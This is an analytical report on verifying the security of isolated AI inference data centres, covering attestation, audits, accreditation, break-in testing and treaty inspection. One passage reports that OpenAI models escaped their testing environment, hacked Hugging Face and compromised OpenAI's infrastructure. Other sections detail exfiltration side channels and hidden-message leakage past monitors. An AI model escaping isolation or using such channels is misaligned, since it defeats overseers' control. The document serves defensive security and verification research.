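Several companies already offer attestation to customers as a reason to trust them. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, goes furthest. Apple publishes the software images its servers run and records their fingerprints in a public log. The phone sends a request only to a server whose attestation matches an entry in the log.

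A log of this kind, called a transparency log, only allows new entries to be added. Each new version includes a fingerprint of everything before it, so the company can't remove or change an old entry without someone noticing. The company can still publish flawed software, but it can't secretly give one customer a special version, because that customer's phone would reject any software missing from the log. Researchers can also examine later what was running on a particular day.

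Other companies give outsiders less to inspect. *OpenPcc* (2026), which calls Apple's design the state of the art, finds Google's privacy claims for Private AI Compute difficult to verify because Google has released neither the code nor a copy of the finished program for inspection. It describes Anthropic's white paper as a high-level overview with no deployable system.

On 25 November 2026, OpenAI said it was testing private inference with a small group of business customers, but it has given no date for general release. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), queries and answers stay encrypted outside isolated hardware, and outsiders are supposed to be able to verify the isolation. A companion system looks for abuse without storing customers' data. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, lists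 software updates and the boundaries of trust among the remaining challenges.

All these services aim mainly to convince users that the company can't read their queries. They give a regulator much less evidence about whether the weights are safe.

### What volunteer auditors caught and missed

Smaller companies have been selling private inference for some time, and their record shows how outside checking works in practice. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains that an auditor obtains the attestations, compares them with published code and looks for anything the host could change without it showing in the attestation. In November 2026, Miller reviewed several recent failures, some of which auditors had nearly prevented.

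One involved Phala, which runs models only on protected hardware. The security researcher HD Moore had planted fake secrets in queries to AI providers and watched for anyone trying to use them. After the results came out, OpenRouter, a service that passes queries to many providers, disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala. The breached Phala server had been running in a bypass mode meant for developers. The attack also relied on a break-in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected hardware. Miller thinks the hardware should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

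At NEAR AI, the weakness was in the protected software itself. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker ran malicious code there by combining a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program that serves models, with another in NEAR AI's own software. A company called teemoon had reviewed all of the dozens of software images NEAR AI had released since July. In August it noticed that SGLang's control functions needed no password, but it missed both flaws the attacker used.

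Auditors took even longer to find a problem at Venice, which resells private inference. The key for encrypting each answer travelled outside the encrypted part of the message, so someone who controlled Venice's server could substitute their own key and read the answer. In four reviews since March, one of them by Miller, volunteers had examined the same code and missed the flaw. An independent researcher reported it in November.

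Public code and attestations made these reviews possible, and the volunteers found real problems, but they had far too much to check. Miller knew of only one professional audit of the software, a 2025 review of a component called dstack, and of no reward programme for people who reported flaws in it. Auditors of an SIDC's fixed software could spend months on one version, whereas teemoon had to keep up with dozens of versions.

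The operator of an SIDC may not want to publish its inference software, because the code could reveal the model's architecture. A fingerprint of secret software shows only that the same unknown program is still running. The operator could let a few trusted reviewers read the code, build it themselves and publish the resulting fingerprint. Other outsiders would then have to trust those reviewers instead of the operator's description of its program.

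### Sending reports through a one-way link

An operator could record a valid report on Monday, install different software on Tuesday and keep sending Monday's report. Attestation systems usually prevent this with a nonce, a random number that the outsider sends and the chip includes in its signed reply. Fuchs (2017), an early proposal for one-way attestation, notes that using a nonce ties creating, sending and checking the evidence closely together. An SIDC could accept a nonce through its inward diode, but every outsider who sent one would be another possible source of hostile messages.

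The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, gives two alternatives in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. Machines can use synchronised clocks or include an epoch ID, a value broadcast to all of them at intervals.

An epoch ID would suit an SIDC. Suppose an independent service publishes an unpredictable number at noon each day. The facility receives it through the inward diode, and every chip includes it in its next report. If the report comes out at 12:30, the chip must have signed it within that half-hour. Any number of outsiders can check the same report without sending anything into the building. The IETF was still drafting a format for such broadcasts in May 2026 (*Epoch Markers*).

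The clock-based method, described in the draft *Time-Based Uni-Directional Attestation* (Fuchs, 2022), can produce a secure log of a machine's past states as well as its present one. A facility that runs intermittently could store its reports and release them at the next scheduled transmission. It would still need a trusted source of time. Otherwise, the operator could set a clock forward and prepare reports in advance. The draft expired without becoming a standard.

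Attestation reports from 2,000 chips, at one kilobyte each, would total two megabytes. An SIDC might send its answers over a 32-kilobit-per-second link, which could carry these reports in a little over eight minutes.

Putting attestation reports in a fixed format would not fully prevent them from leaking an encryption key, because a digital signature looks random and the output checker can't detect data hidden in it. A separate device inside the building could check all the signatures and send out only a short summary in a fixed format, but the outsider would then have to trust that device instead of checking each chip directly.

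A fresh report can still come from the wrong machine, because the operator could pass the noon number to a compliant server in another building and send out that server's reply. The outsider therefore also needs the list of installed chips. Each report could carry a serial number and a fingerprint of the previous report, which would make missing reports obvious. If staff restarted the machines after every batch of queries, each restart would also produce a new measurement.

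### Whose signature a foreign government would accept

Attestations from Intel, AMD and Nvidia chips all depend on certificates from an American company. That should satisfy most American customers and regulators. To accept one, a Chinese official would have to believe that the US government hadn't ordered the company to certify a fake chip or hand over keys from the factory. American officials would presumably have the same doubts about a Huawei chip. Ruiloba Portilla lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems for this kind of verification.

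An allied government is in an easier position. It might accept an American certificate if its own officials had chosen some of the chips at random, watched staff install them and kept a list of them. It would still have to trust the chip maker, but the operator could not swap the machines on its own.

Two rival states could require attestation reports to carry signatures from two chips, one made in each country, so that forging a report would take both keys. But the second chip adds little if it only signs measurements that the first one supplies, because it would sign false measurements too. To measure the software independently, it would need direct access to the machine that holds the weights, and an SIDC's security staff would have good reason to refuse a rival's chip that access.

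RAND's preference for custom equipment makes attestation harder for outsiders to trust. If the operator designs its own boundary device, it may also install the signing key, and the device's attestation is then only as trustworthy as the operator. Outsiders could trust the attestation more if an independent body installed the keys and kept the register of certificates.

### What would have to be built

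Aarne argued for hardware-enabled verifiability in May 2025, before the three physical attacks. A company that linked its chips' attestations to evidence about physical security could show a regulator that it was meeting security requirements from moment to moment. Countries might eventually use the same tools to confirm that a model ran with particular safeguards, or that it reasoned in text people could read.

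There are also commercial reasons for remote attestation. Ruiloba Portilla argues that foreign customers would be more willing to use American cloud services if they could verify that their data was safe, and that importers of American chips could use it to show they were obeying export rules. Advanced AI chips already contain much of the necessary technology, so a buyer might get useful evidence without waiting for an entirely new design.

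The attacks since then weaken the case for relying on chips alone, which strengthens Aarne's argument for combining chips with physical evidence. Chip makers would need memory encryption that detects tampering and doesn't produce the same output each time it encrypts the same data, which Intel says would be costly. They would also have to tie the processor's report to the specific AI chips attached to it, and include in that report the software that manages the links between them.

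The building would need sensors that detect when someone opens a server, and their readings would have to be signed and included in the same chain of reports. Someone would have to keep a register of the installed chips, and standards bodies would have to define what a complete report contains.

New chip features take years to arrive, so the first SIDCs would probably have to rely on seals, sensors and a register to make up for processors with weak memory encryption. Outsiders would need to take part in the installation, because if they arrive after the servers are running, they can seal the machines and list the chips but can't tell whether someone has already extracted a key.

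## Accreditation, audits and break-in tests

Seals, sensors and registers of chips are only as reliable as the people who install and check them. Few outside parties can send their own experts into an SIDC, so most would depend on others to examine it, such as a government inspector, a testing laboratory, an auditor or a team that tries to break in.

### How the US government accredits a secure room

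The closest existing model is the approval of sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the secure rooms that ICD 705 governs. The US Intelligence Community's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2016) describe how officials approve them.

A company can't start without a government sponsor. Slides from SAME (2026), the Society of American Military Engineers, list sponsorship by an accrediting official among the initial requirements. The project team then assesses the risks, starts a construction security plan, fills in a checklist on leaking signals and gets the concept approved, all before it asks builders for proposals.

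Checks continue during construction. SAME's *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire* describes construction surveillance technicians, who monitor whether the builders follow the design and the security plan. The technicians are US citizens with Top Secret clearances and construction experience. Everything that will go into the room, down to bags of screws, is inspected and then held in secure storage.

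When the room is finished, the accrediting official or a delegate inspects it and reviews its plans, procedures and checklists. A certified specialist verifies the protection against leaking signals, and the official may order a search for hidden listening devices. The official then issues a letter of accreditation, which lists any waivers for rules the room doesn't meet. Accreditation usually takes 12 to 18 months, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Leasing SCIF Space* (2025).

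This process would provide good evidence about an SIDC's walls, alarms and shielding, and about what the builders put inside them. It would provide much less evidence about the computers, and would not establish that the data diodes point the right way, because a separate official authorises the information systems in a SCIF.

Officials re-evaluate each room at least every five years, and sooner if the threat, the room or its security record warrants it. Major modifications or more sensitive work require a new accreditation under the latest rules. Replacing an SIDC's model with a much more capable one might count as more sensitive work. According to Holland & Knight, the 2025 revision of the accreditation rules, ICD 705, was the largest since 2010, and many existing rooms will need a complete rebuild to comply.

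US intelligence agencies must accept each other's accreditation of a room that has no waivers, so several agencies could share an SIDC without each repeating the inspection. However, an SIDC has so many cooling pipes and power cables that it may well need waivers, and other agencies could then refuse to accept its accreditation.

### When the company certifies itself

Under the SL5 draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager takes the place of the government's accrediting official. SAME lists the site security manager and the accrediting official as separate members of the planning team on a government project.

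The company also decides which models need protection. Thiergart and colleagues let the applicable parts of ICD 705 vary depending on whether the company is guarding mainly against the theft of weights or also against sabotage and the theft of research. Two companies could therefore truthfully certify their buildings after meeting different rules.

One practical reason for this arrangement is that a company without a sponsor has no accrediting official to ask. An internal inspection can also find real mistakes, and a signed certificate gives a regulator a named person to hold responsible. But the security chief works for a company that may lose a lot of money if the building fails the inspection. The Task Force's *Open Questions* lists the value of self-certification compared with government accreditation as unresolved.

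Government officials, rather than a private certifier, could inspect a building against the Task Force's private standard, much as they now inspect contractors' SCIFs. Rules for such inspections may be coming. At a July workshop held by NIST (2026), Luis Cosio of the Task Force presented "AI705", an adaptation of ICD 705 for AI data centres.

### Certificates for individual products

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating security products. The developer writes a security target, a document stating what the product should do and the environment it assumes. A licensed laboratory checks the product against the security target, and a certification body oversees the laboratory and issues the certificate.

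Products receive one of seven evaluation assurance levels, which in the current standard, CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 15408-5:2023*, run from EAL1, "functionally tested", to EAL7, "formally verified design and tested". Beckert, Bruns and Grebing warn in *Mind the Gap* that the levels measure how rigorously someone has checked the developer's claims, though people often mistake them for a measure of security. A product with one modest claim can reach EAL7, while a more ambitious product may receive a lower level because nobody can check it as thoroughly.

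The two highest levels require formal methods. At EAL7 the developer writes formal descriptions of what the product does and how its design is organised, and proves that the two agree. The proof doesn't cover the manufactured device, so the laboratory also has to test and inspect samples.

Data diodes have reached this level. *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10* (Van der Schoot, 2018) reports on a Dutch diode that passed at EAL7 with two additional requirements (usually written EAL7+). The device has no memory or settings that an attacker could change, and its only connection to the receiving network is a single light source. The evaluators repeated some of the developer's tests and added a few of their own. Their analysis suggested one potential vulnerability, but their attempts to break the device found nothing exploitable. TrustCB (2023) renewed the certificate until September 2028.

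A Danish diode made by Arbit holds the same rating. When Arbit first received the certificate, it said that only two IT products in the world had reached EAL7+. A diode is about as simple as a security product can be. An SIDC's small checking devices might reach the same level, but an AI chip with billions of transistors and a large body of software almost certainly would not.

The Dutch certificate has several limits that matter to an outsider:

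- It covers one version of the product, so a custom diode would need its own evaluation.
- The security target assumes that threats come only from the connected networks, and leaves the building's owner to stop anyone from bypassing or opening the device.
- The developer sponsored the evaluation, and the laboratory's full report is confidential.

### Why certified parts don't make a certified building

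Suppose an SIDC has one certified diode for incoming queries and another for outgoing answers. A technician connects the outgoing diode directly to the inference machines, bypassing the device that checks answers. Both diodes still work as certified, but unchecked data can now leave the building. An ordinary network cable beside a diode would be worse, and it would not affect the diode's certificate either.

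Certification can also leave out the software around a diode. Arbit states that its certificate applies to the hardware platform, while the company develops and maintains its software separately. An SIDC needs programs on both sides of each diode to prepare, repeat and reassemble messages, and a flaw in any of them could expose queries even though light travels through the diode in only one direction.

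DeLong and Rushby argued in *Rethinking EAL7* that Common Criteria should fully cover systems built from components. The current standard includes separate assurance packages for composed products. An evaluator might use one for a diode and its checking device, but the guards, the shielding and the people who hold the keys aren't products. Someone still has to examine the whole building and decide whether it meets the conditions each certificate depends on.

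### Standards without a pass mark

An auditor needs an agreed list of requirements for judging a building. NIST's July 2026 draft, SP 800-239, covers only the computing environment: access, management, computation and storage. It leaves the building, the site perimeter, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related project. NIST concludes that AI data centres still lack established security standards, guidelines and best practices of their own.

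NIST identifies several weaknesses that an auditor of an SIDC would need to examine. Firmware runs beneath the operating system and can bypass many security controls, and malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation. AI chips and their drivers often lack sufficient monitoring. Traditional audits rely on snapshots, which work especially poorly for systems that change constantly. NIST proposes "verification by design", in which engineers build in continuous checks from the start.

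The draft is voluntary, although the law firm Wiley Rein thinks the final version may become part of government contracts (*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, 2026). NIST's guidelines don't apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve, so they might not apply to an SIDC in its most likely use.

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) compared widely used standards, including NIST SP 800-53, ISO 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of data centres that train AI. In February 2026 FAI listed six gaps. Some would matter less in an SIDC:

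| Gap that FAI found | Why existing standards fall short | Importance in an SIDC |
|---|---|---|
| Internal traffic | They concentrate on data entering and leaving, but most traffic runs between AI chips | Still important inside the inference realm |
| Management systems | One compromised controller can affect a whole cluster | Smaller if designers omit remote management |
| Hardware and firmware | There are few suppliers, so buyers have little influence | Still important |
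| Checkpoints, the copies saved during training | They say too little about protecting these portable copies of the model | Mainly a problem at the training site |
| Detection and response | Monitoring tools can't keep up, and stopping a training run is costly | Smaller, because the service can stop |
| Physical security and emissions | They rarely require enough shielding outside classified sites | Still important |

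FAI found that operators either treat AI data centres like ordinary ones or improvise their own controls, with no consistent, proven basis for assurance. It recommends adapting existing standards, as the SL5 Task Force has done.

Some of the missing details are numbers that an auditor would need. NIST suggests limiting the rate of outgoing data at some high-security sites but gives no figure, and the SL5 Task Force lists the threshold as an open question. Without a set threshold, an auditor can confirm that a limit exists but can't fail a building for setting it too high. RAND's figure of 50 gigabytes a month can't serve as the threshold, because RAND did not write its benchmark for compliance.

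### What AI companies claim, and who has checked

The security that Anthropic publicly claims is well below SL5. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its new measures protected model weights against attackers other than states. The measures included limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for sensitive actions, and controls on software changes. Their stated aim is close to RAND's SL3. Anthropic's early 2026 risk report has a section on the security of model weights, but the company redacted one of the appendices.

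Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its rulebook for severe risks, provides for outside review of these risk reports and covers how to choose reviewers and what access they get. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. The trust had not requested a review by September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

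In December, the *Financial Times* reported, as relayed by Faisal, that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. This is the most specific outside assessment, and it is close to what Anthropic claimed for itself in 2025. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) repeat the same story, so they don't independently confirm it. A regulator would want to read the reviews themselves to see which systems the reviewers examined and what they could not test.

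OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, urges governments to strengthen the public institutions that support independent assessments. Brundage and colleagues propose organising these assessments into four AI Assurance Levels, which rank how confident the auditors can be, not how secure the company is.

A level 1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditors query the model from outside, read safety and security documents, and interview staff. A level 2 audit takes months or longer and adds deeper access to the system, unredacted internal documents and some continuous monitoring.

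Either level could expose a careless operator. A level 2 auditor might notice that the written rules require two people to approve access to the weights but the logs show only one. Auditors relying on documents, interviews and access to the model would be much less likely to find a device hidden on a circuit board, or logs that the operator had falsified. For an SIDC, auditors would also have to open servers, trace cables and choose parts to dismantle.

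### What a failed break-in shows

An operator can also hire people to attack the building. Suppose they try 20 times to steal the weights and fail every time. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find the 95% upper bound on p by setting this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The solution is close to 3/n unless n is small. After 20 failures, the success rate could still be about 15% by this approximation, or 14% by the exact calculation. The last column of the table assumes the true rate equals the exact upper bound.

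| Failed attempts | Approximate bound, 3/n | Exact bound | Chance that at least one of ten further attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% | 95% |
| 20 | 15% | 14% | 78% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% | 10% |

These figures are upper bounds, so the true rate may be much lower. But lowering the bound to 1% would require 300 serious attempts. At one a month, that would take 25 years, longer than the building's chips would be in use.

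The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If four teams make five attempts each, and each team uses the same tools and ideas every time, the 20 attempts may provide little more evidence than four independent ones, for which the upper bound is 53%. Changes to the building cause a similar problem, because failed attempts against the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. An SIDC's fixed software helps because testers can keep attacking the same version.

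One successful break-in is stronger evidence than 20 failed attempts, because it proves that a route exists. OpenAI had an unplanned example when its models broke out of their testing environment. They hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. This shows that the isolation failed, but not that an attacker could have taken OpenAI's weights.

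### Why hired testers can't stand in for a state

The upper bound applies only to attackers like the testers. Even a well-funded commercial team is closer to an OC3 operation than to OC5. If a flaw can be exploited only with a secret state technique, the commercial team will fail whether or not the building has that flaw, so even many failed attempts provide no evidence about it.

Hired testers also have to obey the law. They can send employees a deceptive email, but they can't blackmail an employee, bribe workers at a chip factory, or spend five years placing an agent on the staff. A state's best attack may therefore be one that no test includes.

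AI companies are recruiting people from American intelligence, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). They know how state operations work and can design much more realistic break-in tests, so hiring them closes part of the gap between a test and a real state attack. But they can't bring their old agency's unpublished exploits, informants or interception networks with them.

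Operators can learn more from ordinary testers by starting them inside the system. Before the real weights arrive, an operator could load a dummy file of the same size, give the testers full control of the inference machines and challenge them to get the file out. The testers could then show what an attacker might do after breaking in with a zero-day, without needing one themselves. If they failed to get the file out, that would be useful evidence that the diodes and the limit on outgoing data work. RAND's benchmark similarly calls for testing each layer separately, though such tests can miss a flaw that several layers share.

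Only a state could supply a test team that resembles OC5, and even that team might hold back. Using a secret exploit in a test risks exposing it to the operator's monitoring, so an agency may prefer to save its best methods for real targets. It would probably classify the results too. The state would also learn the building's weaknesses, and a foreign customer might worry that it would keep some of them secret for its own use.

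### Who could rely on the findings

A home government is best placed to use this kind of evidence. It can send cleared inspectors while the building is under construction, read the confidential reports on the products inside, and lend a team to try to break in. An ordinary regulator would need help from an intelligence agency, because few regulators employ people who can search a server room for implants.

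A commercial customer would usually receive only the conclusions. It could check that the diodes have current certificates for the right version, and it might see an audit summary. That should be enough to rule out a careless operator, but not to judge whether the building would withstand an attack by a state.

Little of the evidence would carry over automatically to an allied government, because the duty to accept another agency's accreditation applies only within the US Intelligence Community. American rules do allow allied staff to work inside US secure rooms, and a chapter of the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) covers their workspaces. But working in a room doesn't give an ally the right to accredit it.

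Foreign governments recognise product certificates more readily, but only in part. Under the main international agreement, other countries recognise the Dutch diode's certificate only up to EAL2, and under a European agreement up to EAL4. Foreign governments that want EAL7 assurance have to trust the Dutch evaluators or repeat their work.

A rival government would learn, at most, that the American government was satisfied with the building. It would have to rely on inspectors whom the American government had cleared, tests by the intelligence service it trusts least and reports it couldn't read.

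## Inspection between states that do not trust each other

A rival government that can't rely on American inspectors or certificates would want to collect its own evidence at an SIDC. Researchers have worked out ways for it to do this, mostly to prepare for a possible AI treaty. Such a treaty might ban some training runs or allow only models that had passed agreed safety tests, so most of the research concerns what a data centre's chips are computing. Checks on computation don't show whether a third country's spies could steal the weights, because a site could pass them all while an employee walked out with a copy of the model.

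Baker and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their RAND-led report of July 2025. They divide verification into four tasks: confirming that computations happened as declared, testing whether the models and data comply with the rules, accounting for the remaining computing power at known sites, and looking for hidden sites. Their methods don't necessarily cover general cybersecurity, but some could help with it. Devices that record network traffic might confirm that weights stay encrypted whenever they move between chips. Whistleblowers could reveal whether most staff follow the security rules that affect their daily work.

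Under a treaty, the inspector worries that the operator is cheating. If the concern is theft by a third country, the inspector and the operator both want to prevent it, so the inspector has more reason to fear carelessness than deception. But the inspecting state may also want the weights for itself.

### From recorded traffic to a verdict

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, describes a complete inspection system for two hostile states. It works in six steps:

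1. A network tap, a device that copies traffic, records everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers.
2. The tap sends the inspector only hashes of the traffic, which commit the operator to that data.
3. The operator keeps the original data, with a list of what each stretch of traffic contained.
4. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to enter the matching data into a sealed audit room inside its own facility.
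5. Computers in the room check the data against the hashes, repeat the computation and look for forbidden uses.
6. The room releases a very short verdict, which both sides receive.

The operator fails the inspection if the data is missing or doesn't match its hash. If the repeated computation gives a different result, the cause could be a false record or a technical fault. Cankaya leaves open how the two states would decide which it was. This is a serious gap, because a cheating operator could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the treaty would soon collapse if inspectors treated every malfunction as cheating.

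The audit room needs at least three sets of computers from different supply chains. The operator trusts one, the inspector trusts another, and a third party supplies the third. All three receive the same data, and no verdict leaves the room unless they agree. Neither state can be sure that a complicated AI chip hasn't been compromised, so each uses a small, simple device to supervise one. The device gives the AI chip the inputs but withholds the operator's recorded answer, so a compromised chip can't fake a match.

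Random sampling keeps the work manageable because the number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the site. The arithmetic is the same as for failed break-ins. If checking a false record always exposes it, 300 clean checks put the 95% upper bound on false records at about 1%, and 3,000 lower it to 0.1%. An SIDC with a 32-kilobit-per-second link could send about 320,000 answers of 500 tokens a day, so 3,000 daily checks would cover less than 1% of them. At the 0.1% bound, about 320 false answers a day might still escape notice. These are far too few to carry a large model's weights, but one could carry an encryption key.

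To reproduce the original rounding, Cankaya would have the operator record the chip type, the weights, the software, how the model was divided among chips, and how many queries the chips processed together. An SIDC's fixed software would keep most of these constant.

Cryptography might eventually make the audit room unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computation was correct without revealing the private data behind it. In one test that Cankaya cites, an Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 3,000 proofs would take 28 days on one chip, or less than seven hours on 100. However, these proofs use whole-number arithmetic and don't reproduce an AI chip's rounding, so researchers would still need a way to match the proof to the recorded answer.

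### A gateway without a shared trusted chip

Neither state would trust a tap supplied by the other. They could try to build one chip that both accept, but researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a backdoor by changing only the chemical treatment of a few transistors, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that does not need a processor that both states trust. Each state uses its own processors and watches the other's through passive optical splitters. The simplest splitter is a pair of glass fibres fused together so that light entering one continues down both. It has no electronics or software, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope.

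The gateway first removes places where the operator could hide a message. Internet traffic contains numbers that the sender may choose freely, and the gateway replaces them with random ones. If either state chose the replacements alone, it could use them to send a message. So each state commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them. As long as one state picks at random, the other can't control the result. The gateway also releases data on a fixed schedule, so that timing carries as little information as possible.

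The inspector's processor then hashes the contents. A splitter gives the operator a copy of the hashes, and the operator recalculates them to confirm that the processor sent nothing else. Before the hashes leave the building, they pass through one of the operator's devices, which retransmits them with new timing. The inspector's processor uses another splitter to check that this device hasn't changed them.

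Even a hash can reveal a short message. If each hash covered a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the inspector could calculate all 200,000 possible hashes in advance and look up which token was sent. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens together or hashing many packets at once. An SIDC that sorted messages into 16 categories would be especially exposed and would have to combine many answers in each hash.

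The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small group of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less than labour. The operator of a data centre with 100,000 AI chips would also need to store up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. At early 2026 prices, the drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. An SIDC would need almost no extra storage, because a year of answers at 32 kilobits a second takes up about 126 gigabytes.

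An SIDC would also be unusually easy to tap, since its queries and answers cross just two one-way links. The inspector could place the tap on the outgoing link, past the point where the operator encrypts the answers, so the inspector's equipment never handles readable text. The operator would keep the encryption keys and use them in the audit room when the inspector picked a sample.

The largest remaining gap is leakage through the model's answers. Rinberg and colleagues found that answers could still leak data despite recomputation, at a rate that works out to about 0.1 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that at this rate a data centre with 200,000 busy chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. An SIDC using all of its 32-kilobit-per-second link would leak only about 190 bits a second, so leaking 2 terabytes would take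 roughly 2,700 years.

These figures would apply equally if a thief had taken over the inference software. Traffic recording with recomputation is therefore the inspection method most applicable to theft. It would give a foreign government good evidence that nobody was sending the weights out through the approved links, but no evidence about theft by drives, spies or radio signals.

### Leaks that avoid the taps

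A tap is useless if data can get around it. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) treats the operator as a suspect that may have hidden transmitters in its own servers to send out the results of forbidden work. Such leaks can be fast. Researchers have sent 100 kilobits a second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall using only the radio emissions of ordinary memory chips, and 17 megabits a second through steel using ultrasound. Power cables and cooling water can also carry signals.

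The draft SL5 standard calls for shielding that almost eliminates radio leaks. MIRI would instead tolerate a few kilobits a second, because cheaper defences can achieve that. The calculation uses the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry data:

C = B · log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the available frequency range in hertz, and S/N is the strength of the signal divided by the strength of the noise. Inspectors can reduce C by weakening the signal or adding noise. To limit a one-gigahertz-wide channel to one kilobit per second, they have to keep the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

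In the example design, a sheet-metal enclosure surrounds each group of eight server racks, and a jammer inside fills it with radio noise. Sensors check for hidden signals, either during brief pauses in the jamming or by subtracting the known noise. Cooling water falls through open air in a clear tank, which breaks the path for sound. A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if anyone drills up from a tunnel. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks, not including guards and inspections.

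MIRI argues that at 5 kilobits a second, it would take more than three years to move the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter. The arithmetic is correct, since 560 billion bits at 5,000 bits a second would take 112 million seconds, or about three and a half years. But the limit applies to each group of racks, and a large site has many groups. If they all held the same model, each group could send a different part of it, reducing the total time.

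| What leaves | One group at 5 kbit/s | 100 groups at 5 kbit/s each |
|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter model, 8 bits each | 3.5 years | 13 days |
| The same model, compressed eightfold | 162 days | 39 hours |
| 2-terabyte model | 101 years | 1 year |
| The same model, compressed 16-fold | 6.3 years | 23 days |
| 200-megabyte private adapter | 3.7 days | 53 minutes |

A small SIDC would be closer to the middle column, where the argument works well for a large model but fails for small amounts of data. At 5 kilobits a second, an encryption key would leave in a twentieth of a second. The same rate can carry nearly 300 tokens of text a second at 17 bits per token, so a hidden model could send out about 25 million tokens of forbidden work a day.

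Inspectors can use a memory wipe to look for a hidden model. The inspector has the operator fill a machine's memory with random data, then asks for random pieces of it under a strict time limit. If the memory is full of this data, nothing else can be stored there. Cankaya estimates that wiping a large group of servers takes tens of minutes for their working memory and hours for their drives. An SIDC that runs intermittently could schedule the wipe during a planned shutdown, though staff would have to reload the weights afterwards.

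Power cables are the weakest part of the design. Commercial filters let low frequencies through, and by MIRI's figures the 64 cables serving one group could together leak between 640 kilobits and 4.3 megabits a second. At the higher rate, copying out the 70-billion-parameter model would take 36 hours. MIRI expects added noise to cut the leak rate to tens of bits a second per cable. But the design comes from a three-week research sprint, and nobody has yet built and attacked a prototype.

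The argument also depends on what happens to a cheater who gets caught. MIRI assumes that a treaty member loses if inspectors catch it cheating even once, so several imperfect sensors may be enough to deter it. But a third country that steals weights never signed the treaty, and if inspectors find its transmitter after the weights have gone, it still has the model. Defences against such a thief therefore have to keep any leak too slow to be useful, even if nobody notices it.

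### How soon inspection could work

Two large reports published in July 2025 agree that states can't yet reliably verify what a rival's data centres are computing. Baker and colleagues expect that states could still get around technical methods until research makes substantial progress, but give no date for this. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative rate rules on data centre computing as verifiable after five years of serious effort. They also think engineers might design, build and deploy devices outside the AI chips in as little as several months.

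A simple device may be ready within months, but a whole inspection system also needs secure installation, monitoring and somewhere to analyse the evidence. Baker and colleagues give more weight to scale, because precise results might need a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. The most thorough taps would also require redesigning the hardware beside the chips. An SIDC avoids much of this because it is a single building with few links, so inspectors could probably equip one long before they could cover a country's data centres.

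The reports disagree more about the security features inside AI chips. The Oxford Martin researchers treat confidential computing as one of two promising routes, because leading chips already include it. Baker and colleagues see severe, unsolved problems, and estimate that replacing four million flawed H100 chips would cost about $120 billion. The attacks on attestation published that autumn support Baker and colleagues' more pessimistic view.

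The 2026 designs are meant to address this by putting the inspection equipment outside the AI chips, but they are still only designs. Cankaya wrote the system overview and the side-channel study and led the work on the gateway, so agreement among the three isn't independent confirmation. The overview is a draft in which Cankaya asks experts to point out mistakes.

### The precedent of warhead inspection

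Nuclear inspectors have long faced a similar problem, since they sometimes need to confirm that an object is a warhead while its owner wants to keep the design secret. In July 1989, American and Soviet scientists tried this with a real weapon aboard the Soviet cruiser Slava in the Black Sea. The Americans placed a portable gamma-ray detector on a missile's launch tube and found uranium-235 and plutonium-239, which showed that the missile carried a nuclear warhead. They reported in *Science* the following year that such an inspection did not reveal detailed information about the warhead's design.

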